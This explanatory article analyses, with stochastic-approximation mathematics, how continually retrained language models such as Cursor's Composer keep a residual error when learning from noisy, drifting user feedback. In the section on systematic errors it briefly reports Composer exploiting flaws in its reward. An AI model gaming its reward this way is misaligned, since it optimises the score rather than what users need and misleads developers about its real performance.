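# Residual misbehaviour in language models that are continually updated on noisy user feedback

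## How a deployed model keeps learning from its users

Residual misbehaviour is the rate of unwanted conduct that remains in an AI model no matter how long its developer keeps correcting it. The problem is worst for language models that keep changing after release, because some developers retrain them every few hours or days on users' reactions, which are an unreliable guide. Stochastic approximation, the branch of mathematics that deals with this situation, studies how to find the point where the average correction is zero by making repeated small corrections from noisy observations. For simple models of such a process, it gives exact answers about which states the process can settle into.

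A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The developer first sets the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it by training it further towards a narrower goal, such as following instructions or writing code that runs. Most developers then freeze the weights and release the model.

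Nearly all of this training repeats one operation, the stochastic gradient update. The training program takes a batch of examples, works out which small change to each weight would improve the results on that batch, and moves every weight a little way in that direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η gₜ

θₜ stands for the weights after t updates and gₜ for the estimated direction of improvement. The step size η, or learning rate, sets how far one update moves the weights. The process is "stochastic" because gₜ is estimated from a sampled batch, and another batch would have given a somewhat different direction. In reinforcement learning (RL), the batch consists of the model's own outputs, each with a numerical score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

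### A five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, Composer, which reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions. Daily Dose of Data Science, an online course, dates the post to March 2026.

Each cycle begins with the current checkpoint, the model's weights after the latest update. Cursor's software records how programmers react to the model's output, for instance whether they keep an edit or send an annoyed reply. The company collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the reactions into rewards. The training program uses these rewards to calculate an adjustment to all of the model's weights, of which Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report*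 (2026). The new checkpoint must pass a release check before users receive it. Each cycle takes about five hours, so running without interruption would produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year.

The cycle is short so that the model in training is the same, or almost the same, as the model that produced the data (engineers call such data "on-policy"). Feedback on an older version is less useful for deciding what to change in the current one, and Jackson and colleagues add that using it raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

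Cursor measured the benefit on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users at the same time. Composer's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. These figures are also averages, so they do not show how much Composer's behaviour varied from one five-hour checkpoint to the next.

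Jackson and colleagues call the objective "noisy" even with fresh data, and write that it needs large batches before progress shows. Larger batches help because averaging reduces noise. If n reactions err independently, the variance of their average is 1/n of the variance of a single reaction, so averaging 10,000 of them makes the typical error a hundred times smaller. Real users' reactions are only partly independent, since many people work on similar tasks and share similar habits, so the true gain is probably smaller.

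Real use also gives the model only one attempt at each task. In simulated training, a model might try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare the attempts, explains Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. With a single attempt, it is hard to tell a bad answer from a hard task. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in the interview that learning from live users is still inefficient and requires "very large steps". He probably means that each update pools many interactions, rather than that it changes the weights a lot. Cassano adds that the method cannot create a model from scratch, because nobody would use a bad model long enough to teach it anything. Cursor therefore does most of the training in simulation and uses live feedback for refinement.

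### How common the practice is

Cursor first used the technique on Tab, its smaller model that completes code as the programmer types. Few other companies have described anything as fast. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower version at Meta. Meta trained one model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. It then trained a version of Llama, its language model, to write replies that scored highly on this prediction and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety. One run took one to two days on 256 processors. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline. Because the predictor is a fixed summary of past feedback, new reactions can influence such a system only when Meta retrains the predictor.

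Shopify uses experience from production to update its models' weights, a process it calls a "flywheel", according to a case study by ZenML, a software firm. The start-up Trajectory sells a similar loop as a service, and its early customers include Harvey, Decagon and Rogo. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), Trajectory's founder, Ronak Malde, called the present stage "pseudo-continual" because data arrives through use but the updates still happen in offline batches. He said a system that learns immediately is far away.

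Most deployed models do not learn from their users even in this delayed way. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that the information in user interactions is "typically discarded". Ye, Dong and colleagues, in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, call deployment experience "entirely unexploited" under the prevailing approach. Both groups are proposing remedies, and "entirely" is too strong because Cursor and Meta do use deployment experience. But the newsletter Gradient Flow gives much the same picture in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* Of these update cycles, Composer's is the only one its makers measure in hours.

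### Ratings, edits and follow-up messages

A model can only learn from what users leave behind, which is mostly one of three things.

Explicit ratings are the clearest form of user feedback, and the scarcest. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. A million messages would therefore yield about a thousand hearts, and if users react independently, chance would typically move that count by about 32 in either direction. The other 99.9% are ambiguous, because the training data counts a reply without a heart as a negative example whether the user disliked it or never presses the button. Hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as a friendly way to end a conversation.

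Accepted edits are far more plentiful, because programmers produce them as they work. But programmers often change a suggestion after accepting it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of students using code completion, recorded 71 cases in which a student accepted a suggestion slowly, and in 53 of them the student modified it straight away. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of people using Amazon's coding assistant, one participant accepted an entire suggestion and then deleted more than half of it. A system that counted only the accepting keystroke would have recorded each of these cases as a success. Cursor measures whether the edit persists in the codebase, which avoids the worst of this problem, though programmers also delete good code when plans change.

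Rejections have a similar weakness. When an assistant showed suggestions without any delay, *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) found that 8.7% of rejections came within 0.3 seconds, too soon for the programmer to have read anything. A fixed delay before each suggestion cut the share to 1.3%. A training program that ignored timing would have attributed the change to the model. Acceptances also partly reflect the developer's habits. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers who had accepted many before.

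Follow-up messages carry the most information and need the most interpretation. A user may rephrase the request, point out an error, supply the correction or ask for more detail, all of which suggest that the first answer fell short. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the opening request in 109 conversations. When two of them labelled the same conversations, their agreement on the exact kind of feedback was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model given the same task chose the correct label out of six for only 49% of turns. A company that processes millions of conversations has to rely on automatic labelling of this kind, so labelling errors add to the users' own inconsistency.

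Even a correctly interpreted complaint may be a bad basis for changing the answers other users get. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, which would be wrong as a general rule. By their count, which used a language model to classify the complaints, only 47.9% should change the answer for all users who ask the same question.

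User feedback still carries a useful signal, but it is weak enough that the choice of training data matters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers and asked a small model to improve them. It fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. On real conversations the rate rose from 26% to 53%, although there their automatic grader agreed only weakly with human checkers. Training on feedback has produced smaller gains. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight model on 14,000 real conversations from a collection that others had filtered for signs of feedback, and its score on a standard test of instruction-following rose from 83.9 to 85.0. With the same number of unfiltered conversations it reached 84.5, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

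Feedback on longer tasks is harder to learn from because a programmer may judge a session of several hundred actions as a whole. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a final reward as a noisy signal for where in the session something went wrong.

### A model with one weight

Nobody can analyse a trillion interacting weights exactly. Much of the trouble already appears, however, in a model with a single weight θ and a single right value for it, the target θ*. Suppose that θ sets the length of a chatbot's replies in words, and that θ* is the length that would serve users best. Each batch of feedback gives a reading yₜ of where the target seems to be, and the update moves the weight a fraction η of the way there:

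θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η (yₜ − θₜ), with yₜ = θ*ₜ + εₜ

The term εₜ is the random error in the reading, with mean zero and variance r. If replies are now 100 words long, the reading is 170 and η is 0.1, the next checkpoint's replies will be 107 words long. If the true target was 150, the update went in the right direction but slightly too far, since an error-free reading would have given 105 words.

The target can also move. Between consecutive updates, it shifts by a steady amount δ plus a random amount with variance q.

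| Symbol | Meaning | Reply-length example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | the model's weight | replies of 100 words |
| θ* | the target | 150 words would be best |
| η | step size | 0.1: each update covers a tenth of the apparent gap |
| r | variance of the feedback noise, after averaging a batch | 400: readings are typically off by 20 words |
| q | variance of the target's random movement per update | 1: the best length wanders by about a word |
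| δ | steady movement of the target per update | 0.1: one word longer every ten updates |

Statements about this scalar model can be proved, but applying them to a large network is an extrapolation. The argument for it is reasonable near the network's best setting, where almost any smooth measure of error is shaped like a bowl. Along one direction of a bowl, the gradient update takes the form above, up to a constant that η can absorb. The argument is weaker far from the bottom of the bowl. It also leaves out practical details, such as the Adam optimiser that Cursor used for Composer 2, which rescales the step for each weight separately.

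With perfect feedback and a fixed target, each update in the scalar model removes a fraction η of the remaining error. At η = 0.1, less than 1% of the original error is left after 44 updates, which would take about nine days with an update every five hours. (The 0.1 is an illustration, not an estimate for Composer.) Real feedback disrupts this convergence in several ways.

Noise is random error that averages to zero. If a bathroom scale shows 70.2 kilograms and then 69.7 a moment later, its readings are noisy, but the average of many readings is close to the true weight. The programmer who dismisses a good suggestion because the phone rang adds this kind of noise to the feedback.

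Some errors in user feedback are systematic, meaning they do not average to zero, so collecting more feedback does not remove them. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised chatbots for answering requests the chatbots should have refused, and more praise of this kind pushes a model further in the wrong direction. In the reply-length example, if every reading were 20 words too high, the weight would move toward θ* + 20 and fluctuate around it. Composer's exploitation of flaws in its reward is another example of systematic error.

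Drift is a change in the target itself, so feedback that was accurate when it was collected can become outdated. In programming, the target changes as developers hand over larger jobs and software libraries change. The median task in the third edition of Cursor's internal benchmark, which the company bases on its engineers' real sessions, was more than twice the size of the median task in the first. Cursor chose those tasks, so the increase is indirect evidence about users in general, but a model tuned to the earlier work would have had the wrong target.

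More updates remove the gap the model started with. They may also remove the errors caused by noise, systematically wrong feedback and drift, but whether they do, and how much of each error remains if they don't, depends on the step size and on r, q and δ.

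## Why a constant step size never settles

Suppose the best reply length is always 150 words and the feedback is noisy but correct on average. The model converges to 150 words if its steps shrink at a suitable rate, but with a constant step size it gets close and then fluctuates around that length for as long as the updates continue.

### Steps that shrink

Stochastic approximation began with *A Stochastic Approximation Method* by Robbins and Monro (1951). The two statisticians wanted to find the level x at which an experiment gives a chosen average response α, when each trial yields only one noisy response y. Their rule moves x a little after every trial:

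xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ (α − yₙ)

In one of their examples, a trial has only two outcomes, response or no response, as when a laboratory tests doses of a drug. To find the dose at which half the subjects respond, the experimenter lowers the dose after each response and raises it after each non-response. A programmer who keeps or rejects an edit also gives one of two answers. The scalar model is another case of the rule. Its "response" is the apparent gap θₜ − yₜ, the target average is zero, and the update is the familiar one, with a step size ηₜ that may change over time.

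Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared error falls to zero if the step sizes meet two conditions:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … = ∞

η₁² + η₂² + η₃² + … < ∞

(They wrote the first condition in an equivalent but more roundabout form.) The proof also needs bounded responses and an average response that rises with x, with a positive slope at the target.

The first condition ensures that the model can move as far as it needs to. With perfect feedback, update t multiplies the error by 1 − ηₜ. If the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they sum to only 1, and 29% of the starting error remains permanently. A chatbot that began at 100 words would stall near 136. When the steps sum to infinity, the starting error shrinks towards zero.

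The second condition limits the noise. Update t adds a random error with variance ηₜ²r, so if the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the total variance added is finite. The proof uses both conditions. At each update, noise raises the expected squared error by an amount proportional to ηₜ², and the pull towards the target lowers it by an amount proportional to ηₜ. The increases have a finite total, so the expected squared error must approach some limit. If that limit were above zero, the decreases would add up to infinity by the first condition, which is impossible because the squared error cannot go below zero.

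Steps of 1/t meet both conditions: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, while the squares sum to about 1.64. In the scalar model, these steps turn the update into a running average:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (1/t)(yₜ − θₜ) = [(t − 1)θₜ + yₜ] / t

If θₜ is the average of the first t − 1 readings, then θₜ₊₁ is the average of the first t. When the readings' errors are independent, the variance of this average is r/t. With r = 1, the average squared error is 0.001 after 1,000 updates, and it keeps falling.

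Later work has relaxed the second condition. *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation* (Lauand and Meyn, 2024) proves convergence for steps proportional to 1/t^ρ with any ρ between 0 and 1, under assumptions that include a single stable target. For ρ up to 1/2, the squares of these steps sum to infinity, so a finite sum is sufficient but not necessary. The steps must still shrink towards zero, so the proof doesn't cover a constant step (ρ = 0).

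### The noise floor

A constant step meets the first condition and fails the second, because every update adds the same amount of fresh noise, η²r. The scalar model shows exactly how much error this leaves. Write eₜ = θₜ − θ* for the error after t updates. Subtracting θ* from both sides of the update gives

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) eₜ + η εₜ

The new noise εₜ is independent of the old error and averages to zero, so the cross term disappears when both sides are squared and averaged:

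E[eₜ₊₁²] = (1 − η)² E[eₜ²] + η² r

Here E[ ] means the average over all the feedback the model might have received. After many updates this average stops changing. Calling its final value V,

V = (1 − η)² V + η² r

(2η − η²) V = η² r

V = ηr / (2 − η)

This is the noise floor. With r = 1 and η = 0.1, it is 0.1/1.9, or 0.053. That is more than fifty times the error that steps of 1/t leave after 1,000 updates. Another million updates at η = 0.1 would leave the error at 0.053.

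The floor exists because the model discards old evidence as fast as it gains new. At η = 0.1, the latest reading makes up 10% of the current weight, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. This weighted average is only as accurate as a plain average of (2 − η)/η = 19 readings, however long the model has been learning.

The table applies both rules to the reply-length example, where r is 400 and the chatbot starts 50 words from the target. "Typical distance" is the square root of the average squared error.

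| Updates | Time at one update every five hours | Typical distance, constant step of 0.1 | Typical distance, step of 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 days | 18 words | 6.3 words |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 4.6 words | 2.0 words |
| 1,000 | 7 months | 4.6 words | 0.6 words |
| 10,000 | 6 years | 4.6 words | 0.2 words |

The weight keeps changing under the constant step, but the probability of finding it at any given distance from the target settles down. This settled pattern is called the stationary distribution. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2018) proves that exactly one such distribution exists for any number of weights, if the error surface is a smooth bowl that curves upwards everywhere and the step is not too large. The paper also derives the exact spread for a quadratic bowl, and with one weight the formula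 reduces to ηr/(2 − η).

In the proof, two copies of the model start in different places and receive the same feedback noise. In the scalar model, the noise cancels in the difference between them, so each update multiplies that difference by 1 − η. Two chatbots that began 200 words apart would be within two words of each other after 44 updates. The influence of the starting point therefore decays exponentially, and every run converges to the same distribution.

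When the target is fixed, the main advantage of a constant step is that it removes the starting error quickly. The 1/t rule in the table also does this, but only because its first step has size 1, which replaces the starting value with the first reading. A first step that large would be unsuitable for a finished language model, because a single batch would overwrite it. A more cautious schedule, 1/(t + 9), starts at 0.1 and shrinks from there. It needs 891 updates to remove 99% of the starting error, while a constant step of 0.1 needs 44. *Quantifying Normality* (Haque, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds with the same contrast for a much wider class of problems: the influence of the start falls exponentially under a constant step, but only as a power of t when the steps are proportional to 1/t. A shrinking step also makes the model slower and slower to respond if the target moves.

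For small steps, V is close to ηr/2, so the typical distance from the target is proportional to √η. To halve that distance, a developer has to cut the step to a quarter of its size. In the reply-length example, a step of 0.025 reduces the distance from 4.6 words to 2.3, but the model then takes 182 updates instead of 44 to lose 99% of its starting error.

### When the average is wrong too

In the scalar model the errors balance, so the average reply length over many checkpoints is exactly 150 words. This depends on the pull towards the target growing in proportion to the distance from it, which is true only of a quadratic bowl. Dieuleveut and colleagues proved that on other smooth bowls the mean of the stationary distribution generally differs from the target by an amount of order η.

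Suppose the bowl is lopsided, so that when replies are e words too long, the average pull back is e + 0.01e². Replies ten words too long then meet a pull of 11, and replies ten words too short a pull of only 9. In the long run the upward and downward pulls must cancel, since otherwise the distribution would still be moving, so the average of e + 0.01e² must be zero. The average of e² is the noise floor, which is 21 in this example, so the average of e is about −0.01 × 21. The chatbot's replies therefore average about 0.2 words too short, even though the feedback contains no systematic error.

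That is negligible compared with a typical distance of 4.6 words, and it becomes even smaller relative to that distance as the step size shrinks, because it scales with η while the distance scales with √η. It matters mainly when a developer has already removed most of the random variation.

The loss surface of a large network is not a single bowl, so the theory guarantees less. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement that the surface curve upwards everywhere. It requires only that the surface rise steeply enough far from the centre, along with some conditions on the noise. An example is x² + 10 sin x, a broad bowl with ripples in it. The paper proves that a constant step size still leads to a unique stationary distribution. But without further assumptions about the surface near its low points, the paper's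 bound on the distance from those points does not shrink with the step size. The √η rule was proved for single bowls, so applying it to a trillion-weight model is an extrapolation.

### Averaging checkpoints

A developer can reduce the random part of the error without changing the step size by averaging the weights of many checkpoints. In the scalar model, the average of N successive checkpoints has a variance of about r/N once N is large. When r = 1, averaging a thousand checkpoints reduces the squared error to 0.001, the same level that steps of 1/t would have reached.

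The average has to cover a long period because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their errors. At η = 0.1, each checkpoint keeps 90% of the previous one's error, so averaging ten in a row lowers the variance by only about 27%. The starting error also fades more slowly from the average than from the latest checkpoint. If the first checkpoint was 50 words off, the average of 1,000 is still about half a word off for that reason alone. The usual remedy is to leave out the early checkpoints.

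Averaging does nothing about the order-η shift, since the average converges to the mean of the stationary distribution and that mean is in the wrong place. Dieuleveut and colleagues remove most of the shift with Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, a method from numerical analysis. They run the training twice, with steps η and 2η, and average each run. The second average is shifted about twice as far as the first, so doubling the first and subtracting the second cancels the shift:

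2 × (θ* + ηΔ) − (θ* + 2ηΔ) = θ*

Here Δ is the shift per unit of step size, and the developer does not need to know its value. A term of order η² remains, and the variance rises slightly.

These predictions were tested by fitting a logistic regression (a simple model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes) to ten million simulated observations. With a constant step, the error fell and then levelled off. Halving the step lowered that level by a factor of about two without averaging and about four with it, as the theory predicts for an error that depends on squared distance. With extrapolation, the error levelled off much lower still.

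For a model that learns from its users, averaging checkpoints is easy because the developer can release the average while a separate copy continues training. Extrapolation would be harder because it requires a second run with a different step size. Users react to the replies they receive, so the second run would need its own share of the users or would have to learn from reactions to another model's replies. Averaging also has a drawback when the target moves, because older checkpoints were trained toward an earlier target.

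### Batches that resemble each other

All of this assumes that the errors in each batch are independent of those in the last, which is doubtful when a new batch closes every five hours. Consecutive batches will include feedback from many of the same people working on the same projects, and office hours, weekends and deadlines will affect several batches in a row.

Suppose the noise in each batch has a correlation of β with the noise in the previous batch. Errors in the same direction then accumulate before the updates can correct them. In the scalar model with η = 0.1 and r = 1, the noise floor rises from 0.053 to 0.14 at β = 0.5, and to 0.50 at β = 0.9. Averaging still works but needs (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as many checkpoints, which is 3 times as many at β = 0.5 and 19 times as many at β = 0.9.

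The mean stays on target as long as the noise is additive, meaning that its size does not depend on the current weight. Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2025) showed in *The case for and against fixed step-size* that noise that is both multiplicative (its size depends on the weight) and correlated over time can shift the mean by an amount of order η, even in a linear problem. Averaging does not remove this shift.

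Consider a single weight with a target of 10 and β = 0.9, where the noise grows with the weight. A run of positive errors pushes the weight up, which makes the next errors, probably also positive, larger. A run of negative errors pushes it down and makes the next errors smaller, so the weight strays further above the target than below it. With the best of the five constant steps tested, 0.0028, the weight still averaged about 10.29. Five schedules with shrinking steps gave about the same variance and less bias. The reply-length chatbot would have this problem if long replies drew more erratic reactions than short ones and impatient users came in waves.

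Lauand and colleagues conclude that a constant step size can suit ordinary optimisation, but that a shrinking one is preferable in reinforcement learning, where noise is typically multiplicative and correlated. Their reinforcement-learning experiments use small problems in which the computer estimates future costs, which is very different from training a language model on user reactions. The same mechanism could operate in language-model training, but the size of any shift is unknown.

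### How close the errors are to a bell curve

The noise floor gives only the average squared error. A developer also needs the shape of the error distribution to know how often a checkpoint will be far from the target. The traditional answer is a Gaussian, or bell curve, because the weight's error is a sum of many small independent errors. Under a Gaussian, about 5% of checkpoints lie more than twice the typical distance from the target. In the reply-length example, roughly 80 of the year's 1,750 checkpoints would be off by more than nine words.

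The classical theorems guarantee this shape only as the step size η approaches zero. In 2026, two overlapping research groups worked out how good the approximation is at a given step size. In *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues divide the error by √η so that its scale no longer depends on the step size. They prove that the distance between the scaled error's distribution and a Gaussian is at most of order √η log(1/η). Their theorem covers independent noise and one form of correlated noise. Haque and colleagues obtained a similar bound for independent noise, along with bounds for shrinking steps.

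Both bounds contain constants that depend on the problem, but their form is informative. The quantity √η log(1/η) is about 0.09 at η = 0.0001 and about 0.73 at η = 0.1. Since the scaled error itself has a typical size of about 0.7 when r = 1, the theorem guarantees little at the larger step. (If the noise is itself Gaussian, the scalar model's errors are exactly Gaussian at any step size.)

The guarantee is weakest for the largest errors. Wang and colleagues also bound the difference between the true probability of an error beyond a given size and the Gaussian probability, but their bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to that size, while the Gaussian probability falls far faster. A few standard deviations out, the bound is larger than the Gaussian probability itself, so these results cannot be used to estimate how often such large errors occur.

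The error distribution also changes shape when the bottom of the bowl is very flat. For convex problems without a minimum amount of curvature, Wang and colleagues find that the errors are no longer Gaussian and no longer scale with √η. This part of their analysis rests on unproved assumptions, which they support with simulations. If the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance from the minimum, for instance, the typical distance is proportional to the fourth root of η. For a step size of 0.0001, that factor is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Large networks usually have many directions in which changing the weights hardly affects the output on the training data, so the weights may wander much further in those directions than the scalar model suggests.

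### Larger batches

Besides the step size, a developer can adjust the number of reactions in each batch. Robbins and Monro already allowed for this in 1951, by taking a group of observations at each level and using their average. If a single reaction has variance s and each batch contains n independent reactions, then r = s/n and the noise floor is

V = ηs / [n(2 − η)]

For small steps, the error floor depends on the step size η and the batch size n only through the ratio η/n. Quadrupling the batch lowers the floor about as much as quartering the step size, without reducing the share of the remaining error that each update removes.

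If the number of users is fixed, a batch of reactions four times as large takes four times as long to collect, so a five-hour cycle becomes a twenty-hour one. Removing 99% of the starting error then takes 44 updates over 37 days. Keeping the five-hour cycle and cutting the step to 0.025 takes 182 updates over 38 days, with nearly the same noise floor. With a fixed flow of feedback, enlarging the batch and shrinking the step are therefore almost interchangeable, and a developer who wants less noise must accept a slower response. Improving both requires more users or more informative feedback.

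Shared errors limit how much larger batches can help. If every pair of reactions in a batch has a correlation of 0.01, because of a holiday or a widely shared complaint, a batch of 10,000 is only as informative as 99 independent reactions, and making it even larger would add almost nothing.

### Can a large network satisfy everyone?

The noise floor exists because individual corrections differ even when the weights are at the target. A serious objection to this account is that a large network can have enough weights to fit every example in its training data, which researchers call interpolation. When the weights fit every example, every correction is zero and the noise disappears. Yu and colleagues cite several studies that found benefits from constant steps in models of this kind.

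The objection is mathematically correct. If the noise in the scalar model is always as large as the current distance from the target, it vanishes at the target. At η = 0.1, each update then multiplies the average squared error by 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the error falls to zero even with a constant step size.

Interpolation requires a single setting of the weights that satisfies every reaction, and none exists if two users want different things from the same reply. Suppose one user wants 120 words and another wants 180, and nothing in their prompts distinguishes them. At 150 words, the correction from the first user is a cut of 30 words and the correction from the second is an increase of 30. The average correction is zero, but the individual corrections have a variance of 900. Adding weights to the network does not change this. If users only vote "shorter" or "longer", the noise is greatest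 at the target, because the votes cancel only when users are evenly split, which is also when the votes vary most.

Measurements suggest that this kind of disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections in which several people compared the same pair of chatbot replies. Leaving out cases where everyone was close to neutral, the annotators disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. In a sample of these disagreements, the most frequent cause was length, which played a part in 38% and 44% of cases. In one example, the annotators chose between answers of 356 and 53 words to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Mistakes in the replies that some annotators may have missed played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases.

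Zhang and colleagues object to treating such disagreement as "simple noise", since most of it reflects real differences in what people want. The distinction makes no difference to the noise floor, because even if every user is perfectly consistent, each batch contains a random selection of users, and the average correction varies with the selection.

Two later studies also found frequent disagreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) suggests that such figures can exaggerate the conflict. Its five annotators agreed only moderately over 120 pairs of answers, but in 63% of their disagreements, one annotator saw a tie and the other preferred one answer. When two annotators both had a preference, they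 usually preferred the same answer. A tie and a preference still produce different corrections, but these differ less than the corrections from two opposite preferences.

A model that knows who is asking could give each user the length they prefer, which would remove some of the conflict but not all of it, because the same person can also give different answers to the same question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When the first preference was strong, the figure was 74%. The sample is small, and in some of the other comparisons participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the opposite reply.

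All four studies used recruited annotators, so the rates may differ among users of a deployed product. Interpolation also applies to a fixed dataset that the training program can revisit. A deployed model instead receives new reactions with every batch, and fitting the earlier ones perfectly does not guarantee that it will fit the new ones.

The objection is stronger when users want the same thing. If everyone wants the code to pass its tests, the corrections for that behaviour could all shrink as the model improves. The noise floor within a single model is therefore probably low for some behaviours and high for matters of taste such as length. But these behaviours share weights, so updates driven by disagreement about length may also disturb how the model writes code.

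## Following a target that moves

Shrinking the step size over time removes the noise floor only if the target stays fixed. A model in daily use has a moving target, and it trails that target by a distance called the lag. Smaller steps average out more of the noise but increase the lag. The tracking error, the average squared distance between the model and the target, includes the effects of both noise and lag.

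### New tasks, new facts and changed preferences

In its March report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared what people used its Claude models for in November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because some students were on holiday and partly because more casual users had signed up. A model updated every five hours would have about 430 updates in three months, so a change of seven percentage points averages 0.016 points per update.

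Usage also changes much faster than that. A June report by Anthropic (2026) puts personal use at about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply two days later.

Frequent updates do little to help a model track swings like these. Suppose the target follows a smooth weekly wave and the model updates every five hours with a step of 0.1. In the scalar model, the weight swings about half as far as the target and lags it by 31 hours. The gap between model and target is still 92% as large as it would be if the weight had stayed fixed. However, a prompt usually shows whether the user wants a recipe or help with a tax form, so a network that does both well need not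 change its weights when the mix of tasks changes. The mix matters when tasks compete for the same weights or when the model handles the new tasks badly.

Facts change abruptly, when a new value replaces an old one. *WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) compared the public database Wikidata on two dates 784 days apart and found 327,688 changes. Most were additions, but 32,875 replaced an old value with a new one. That is about 42 replacements a day, or nine per five-hour cycle, although many were only new population figures. The rate depends on the kind of fact. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026), a small study of 107 Wikipedia articles, found groups of facts that aged differently. In every group, the longer a value had stood, the less likely it was to be replaced soon. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on facts that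 change quickly, such as who coaches a team or heads a government.

Preferences are harder to measure, because a changed answer may be a change of mind or a slip. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked about 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, people reversed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. Some of this was real movement, since decision rules fitted to a person's answers agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was only −0.12. They conclude that it is rarely possible to tell from choices alone why a person changed. In the scalar model, this is the problem of telling r from q, which matters because the step should be smaller when there is more noise and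 larger when there is more movement.

*WASP* (2026) offers indirect evidence over longer periods by testing how well a language model predicted a person's next text after reading some of their earlier ones. Recent texts helped most. Measured against a baseline of reading a stranger's texts, the benefit of the person's oldest texts was about half that of the newest in one dataset and only 7% in the other. Some of that decline may reflect changes in what people wrote about rather than in their preferences.

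A model that serves everyone follows the average of its users' preferences. When users change their minds independently, the changes largely cancel out, so this target moves mainly when something affects many users at once, such as a new version of a popular software library.

These figures count conversations, facts or answers, so they are not values of q or δ, which describe how far the best weights move. Nobody has measured that movement for a deployed language model. In the numerical examples below, the target moves by 0.01 per update and the noise variance is r = 1, so each movement is a hundredth of the typical error in one reading.

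### Shrinking steps fall behind

With steps of 1/t, the weight is the average of all the readings so far. Suppose the target moves steadily, so that θ*ₜ = δt. The average of the first t targets is δ(t + 1)/2, but the target has by then reached δ(t + 1). The lag is the difference:

lag = δ(t + 1)/2

With δ = 0.01, the model trails the target by about 5 after 1,000 updates, a squared error of about 25. A model that just copied the latest reading would have a squared error of only 1.

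Random movement in the target causes less error, but the error still grows. If the movement has variance q per update, averaging past targets gives a squared error of about qt/3 after t updates. With q = 0.0001, a typical movement of 0.01 per update, the squared error is about 0.03 after 1,000 updates and 0.33 after 10,000.

Slower schedules such as 1/√t also fail. To keep pace with a target that moves steadily by δ per update, the weight must also move by δ per update. Each update moves the weight by the step size times the lag, so as the step size shrinks towards zero, the lag needed to keep pace grows without limit. The step size must therefore stop shrinking at some point.

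### The best constant step

Let eₜ = θₜ − θ*ₜ be the model's error. After each update the target moves by δ plus a random amount wₜ, which has mean zero and variance q, so

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) eₜ + η εₜ − δ − wₜ

Take random wandering first, with δ = 0. The feedback noise εₜ and the movement wₜ are independent of the old error, so squaring and averaging gives, in the long run,

V = (1 − η)² V + η² r + q

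V = (η² r + q) / [η(2 − η)]

When q = 0, this is the noise floor. For small steps, V is roughly ηr/2 + q/(2η). The first term is the error from noise, which grows with the step size η, and the second is the error from the target's movement, which shrinks as η grows.

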